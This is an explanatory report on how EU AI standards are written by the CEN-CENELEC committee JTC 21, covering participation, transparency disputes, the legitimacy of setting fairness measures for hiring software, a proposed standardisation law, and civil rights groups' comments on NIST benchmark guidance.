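An independent recheck may be the easiest of the missing conditions to add. A second team with the same access could repeat a random sample of METR's analyses and publish only whether it reached the same conclusions, which would reveal no trade secrets. OpenAI already has four assessors and could ask one to recheck another's work, but a recheck by a team OpenAI hadn't chosen would be more convincing.

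## Who writes AI standards and whether they should settle questions of rights

Even an honest auditor can only check software against requirements that somebody else has written. For the hiring software, somebody has to decide whether it may wrongly flag 20% of dependable applicants under 30 but only 5% of older ones. The EU AI Act doesn't specify this. If a harmonised standard ever does, it will be written by JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

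Standards committees have long made choices that affect other people, such as how hot the handle of a coffee pot may get. Nobody wants to be burned, but younger and older applicants may have opposite interests in the choice of a fairness measure. The Commission also asked the two organisations for standards that would help minimise risks to safety and fundamental rights, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe*.

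### From the request to the Official Journal

| Stage | Who decides | Who can read the text |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a standard | The Commission | Anyone |
| Drafting | Experts in a working group | People taking part in the work |
| Public enquiry | The working group, which deals with the comments | Anyone interested, through a national standards body |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | People taking part in the work |
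| Review and citation | The Commission | Anyone, free of charge, once the Commission has cited the standard |

National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, appoint most of the experts who write standards, so someone who wants to take part usually applies in their own country. These bodies also cast the formal votes, and larger countries' votes count for more. European organisations that represent consumers or workers can argue in working groups for changes to a standard, but they can't vote on the result.

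European Commission officials attend JTC 21 as observers. In February 2026 seven were registered, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't write or vote on the text.

### Who takes part

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that a few large technology companies dominate the work on AI standards. In reply, the European Commission cites a survey that a task group of the standards committee JTC 21 began in March 2025. The survey found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts.

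The survey doesn't settle the matter, partly because the Commission gave no response rate. Suppose a committee has 120 experts from companies and consultancies and 80 others. If 30% of the first group and 60% of the second respond, the others make up 57% of respondents (48 of 84) but only 40% of the committee. An "independent" may also be a consultant with industry clients. And a head count is a poor measure of influence, since one company's full-time standards expert may write more of the text than five academics who join the occasional call.

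Outsiders can't easily check. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

Helping to write a standard is expensive mainly because it takes so long. EN 18286, the quality-management standard, came just over three years after the Commission's first request. An expert who worked on it one day a week throughout would have spent about 140 working days, or €84,000 at €600 a day. Some national bodies also charge for a seat on a committee. A company that plans to sell hiring software across Europe can treat this as a business expense and learns early what the rules will be, while a charity for disabled jobseekers would have to take the money from its other work.

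The EU pays part of the bill for four organisations that the law recognises as representing groups with fewer resources. The European Commission gives these average yearly amounts, which cover standards of every kind:

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | EU grants per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
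| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Seems mostly to monitor the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness and joins technical discussions |

At €80,000 a person, ETUC's grant would pay for four or five people to follow standards work on everything from machinery to AI. The Commission says EU funding offsets most of these organisations' costs but acknowledges that the length and expense of the process still hinder them. Other participants include 5Rights, which works on children's rights, and Equinet, a network of public equality bodies.

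The experience of ANEC, a consumer organisation, shows that a group can take part in writing standards while being dissatisfied with the process. *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) says that ANEC's experts worked on EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability, but it names no clause that changed as a result. In a position paper with BEUC, another consumer organisation, ANEC described the European system as "dominated by industrial actors" and lacking in transparency. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) quotes the position paper and adds that civil society groups often have only observer status.

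The Commission defends a large role for industry on the grounds that companies know the technology and are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to include many engineers when a working group decides how to test a model against hidden instructions in a CV, but a weaker one when the group decides how many dependable applicants a model may wrongly reject, because that isn't a technical question.

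### The Malamud ruling and what it left open

Until recently, people often had to buy a harmonised standard to find out what it required. The nonprofit Public.Resource.Org and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for copies of four such standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, and in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it. The Court reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects and that people must have free access to the law, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosure.

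This helps a rejected applicant learn what a cited standard required of the hiring software, but it doesn't show how the committee arrived at that requirement. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the bodies that take part. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting that isn't in the official minutes should not reveal who else attended or whom those people work for.

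In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for one working group's agendas and minutes. The Commission answered that it had no documents showing the affiliations and didn't receive the agendas and minutes directly. By then Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, make consultants name their clients, and secure a better balance of interests.

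The European Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it. It argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so the Malamud ruling doesn't cover them, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

The first part of this is a fair reading of a judgment about finished standards but a poor argument for secrecy. A bill before parliament has no legal effect either, and people want to read it while they can still change it. The public enquiry partly addresses this concern, since anyone interested can comment on the full draft, but they still can't see which options the working group rejected earlier or who argued against them. The commercial argument applies better to draft texts, which resemble something the standards bodies sell, than to a list of employers.

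The Commission also rejected using the rules for its own expert groups for JTC 21. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which the Commission said would exclude every company that makes AI systems. A ban on conflicts probably would do that, but the complaint mostly asked for disclosure, which would exclude nobody.

In an April 2026 letter, published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

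The European Ombudsman's decision, dated 25 November, found no maladministration. According to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

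The Ombudswoman cleared the Commission of poor administration, but that doesn't settle whether JTC 21 should be making these choices at all. She also can't force the Commission to follow her suggestions.

### The argument about legitimacy

The case against leaving rights to standards bodies is that setting a standard can mean deciding who is harmed by a system's mistakes. The hiring software can't have both equal precision and equal error rates, so whoever picks one of them decides whether that is the retailer, the younger applicants or the older ones. In a democracy, people normally expect a legislature or a court to make such decisions, because voters can replace legislators and courts have to give public reasons. Voters can't replace the members of JTC 21, who also don't have to give public reasons for their decisions.

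A committee's choice matters because it is more than advice; the presumption of conformity gives a cited standard legal effect. That is why Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2021 that "standardisation is arguably where the real rulemaking in the AI Act will occur", a line that Berendt and colleagues quote.

Berendt and colleagues add that the safeguards on participation are weak. Under the Act, people who write standards "shall seek" a balanced representation of interests, but they don't have to achieve it. The Act also requires the Commission to consult member states' representatives and an advisory forum before it requests a standard, but the Commission issued its first request in 2023, before the Act was in force.

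Although standards are voluntary, few suppliers will want to do without them in practice. Suppose following the standard costs a supplier €30,000, while using its own method costs €50,000 plus a one-in-ten risk that an authority rejects the method, which would cost another €200,000. Using its own method therefore has an expected cost of €70,000. Most suppliers would follow the standard even if they thought its fairness measure was wrong, and applicants would have no say in that decision.

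The European Commission's review is a better reply, because evidence suggests it is more than a formality. The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's article on quality management because it found that the international standard used "risk" in a fundamentally different sense. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object to it, though the Commission decides whether to withdraw it.

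However, the Commission says it may not interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. Under its review checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and should avoid interpreting legal requirements. These two criteria are hard to satisfy together when the subject is fairness. If a standard requires suppliers to "use a suitable fairness measure", they can choose whichever one makes their product look best. If it requires equal error rates, the committee has arguably interpreted what the law means by discrimination.

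Defenders can also argue that standards are needed because legislators can't write test procedures for every kind of AI system, or rewrite them each time the technology changes. Without a standard, the supplier of the hiring software would decide for itself what counts as acceptable. A committee that includes ANEC, Equinet and some academics has a better claim than the supplier to make that decision. This is probably the most persuasive defence of the system, though it is a stronger argument for having some public rule than for having JTC 21 write it.

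The presumption also covers only the AI Act's own requirements, which is less than critics sometimes imply. European law against age discrimination in employment still applies, so a 25-year-old whom the software wrongly rejected could go to court even if the supplier had followed every standard. But they would first have to suspect that something was wrong, and a court might be reluctant to rule against software that met an official standard.

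### Three ways to write a fairness standard

In *Three pathways for standardization* (2024), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, who criticised the Act's reliance on acceptable risk, describe three ways standards bodies could handle hard questions of rights. They could answer the questions themselves, which raises the problem of legitimacy. They could limit standards to what people already agree on, which leaves the hard questions to developers and may give everyone else a false sense of safety. Or they could require "ethical disclosure by default", meaning minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to each use have the information to decide.

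For the hiring software, the three approaches might produce these requirements:

| Approach | What the standard might require | Who then decides what is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | The share of dependable applicants wrongly flagged may differ by at most five percentage points between age groups | The committee |
| Follow existing agreement | The supplier must choose an appropriate fairness measure and explain the choice | The supplier |
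| Require disclosure | The supplier must publish precision and both error rates for each age group | The retailer and others involved where the software is used |

The paper favors disclosure. The advantage is that engineers would specify how to measure an error rate, which they are good at, and leave open how high the rate may be. In the retailer's case, everyone would see the 20% and 5% figures.

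Disclosure still doesn't remove the committee's influence. If the standard required figures by age and sex but not by disability, people would be less likely to notice unfairness to disabled applicants. Local decisions can also exclude the people most affected. A retailer might discuss the figures with its staff but not with the applicants it rejected. So disclosure works best if a public authority also sets a limit that no retailer can waive.

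Under the AI Act, if standards are missing or inadequate, the European Commission can adopt common specifications, technical requirements that it approves itself. A limit on unequal error rates would then come from an institution that answers to the European Parliament. But in February 2026 the Commission said it wasn't planning any common specifications for the AI Act. It preferred to help JTC 21 finish its standards and to issue guidance in the meantime.

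### A proposed new law on standards

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standards. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal would give European and national standards bodies stronger duties to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities. Public repositories would give free access to standards developed under EU law, as the Court's rulings require. The Commission could also let other standards organisations contribute to urgent or specialised work.

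*Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), by ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation that promotes open technologies, describes a change that would require standards bodies to publish a list of every interested party that takes part in developing each standard. This would directly address Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint and make disputes about who dominates JTC 21 much easier to settle. The list may not reveal whom a consultant works for, though, unless it has to include clients.

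The proposal is also meant to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. This could help small organisations, since the length of the process is one of their main difficulties. Shortening the gaps between meetings would save everyone money, but if the time is cut from consultations instead, organisations with full-time staff ready to respond would have an advantage. JTC 21 is already under pressure to work faster. In autumn 2025, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC had postponed new AI projects outside the Commission's request and adopted exceptional measures to speed up the late standards.

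Reactions so far depend on what each group hopes to gain. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which expects it to benefit open-source communities. Small Business Standards and two other business associations supported the proposal's aims in December in their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), but called for stronger representation of small companies. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so JTC 21 may well finish most of its standards for high-risk AI under the old rules.

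Berendt and colleagues want more than this. They recommend greater representation for civil society and academics in standards work, audits that include the communities affected, and compulsory independent audits. (Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing and certification company, which could gain business from the last of these.)

### What civil rights groups asked of NIST

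The United States has almost the reverse arrangement. NIST, a public agency, publishes its drafts and lets anyone comment, but its guidance is voluntary and gives companies no presumption of compliance with any law. Rights can still be left out of the process, as 18 civil rights and civil society groups argued on 31 March 2026 in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a response to the draft of AI 800-2, which covers benchmark tests for language models.

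The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), which led the letter, had used the draft guidance to test whether several language models showed racial bias when they recommended houses to buyers. One form of bias it tested for was steering, which means directing people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. The NFHA concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, when the evaluator chose what to measure. An evaluator could follow the rest of the guidance perfectly and still never check for steering.

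The groups therefore asked NIST to build two legal ideas into the guidance for high-stakes uses. Disparate treatment means giving different answers to people who differ only in a protected characteristic such as race. A tester can look for it by sending a model two requests that differ only in the buyer's race. Disparate impact means that a rule applied to everyone has worse results for one group. A model that recommends areas where previous buyers had high credit scores might pass the first test and still keep many Black buyers out of neighbourhoods with good schools.

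They also wanted evaluators to:

- record whether the benchmarks they choose can detect such differences at all
- report results separately for each protected group
- treat discrimination as a worst-case behaviour that they must test for wherever civil rights law applies
- keep monitoring systems after release, and combine automated tests with human review and field tests

NFHA's trial supports the last request. Its staff read the raw data and found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. The trial showed that evaluators cannot repeat a test if the company behind the model that grades the answers withdraws that model. In the letter, NFHA also asks for new public benchmarks in housing, lending, employment and other fields, because existing ones were not designed to find this kind of discrimination.

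NIST could reasonably reply that AI 800-2 is a general guide to running benchmarks, and that requirements for housing belong in a separate document or in law. A developer testing a model's algebra doesn't need a section on steering. But the groups limited most of their requests to high-stakes uses, and the draft already advises evaluators on how to define their objectives. A stronger objection is that the guide is voluntary, so NIST can't make anything in it mandatory. Even if NIST accepted every request, a company selling a house-recommendation tool could leave out the discrimination tests, and a buyer would have to know to ask for them.
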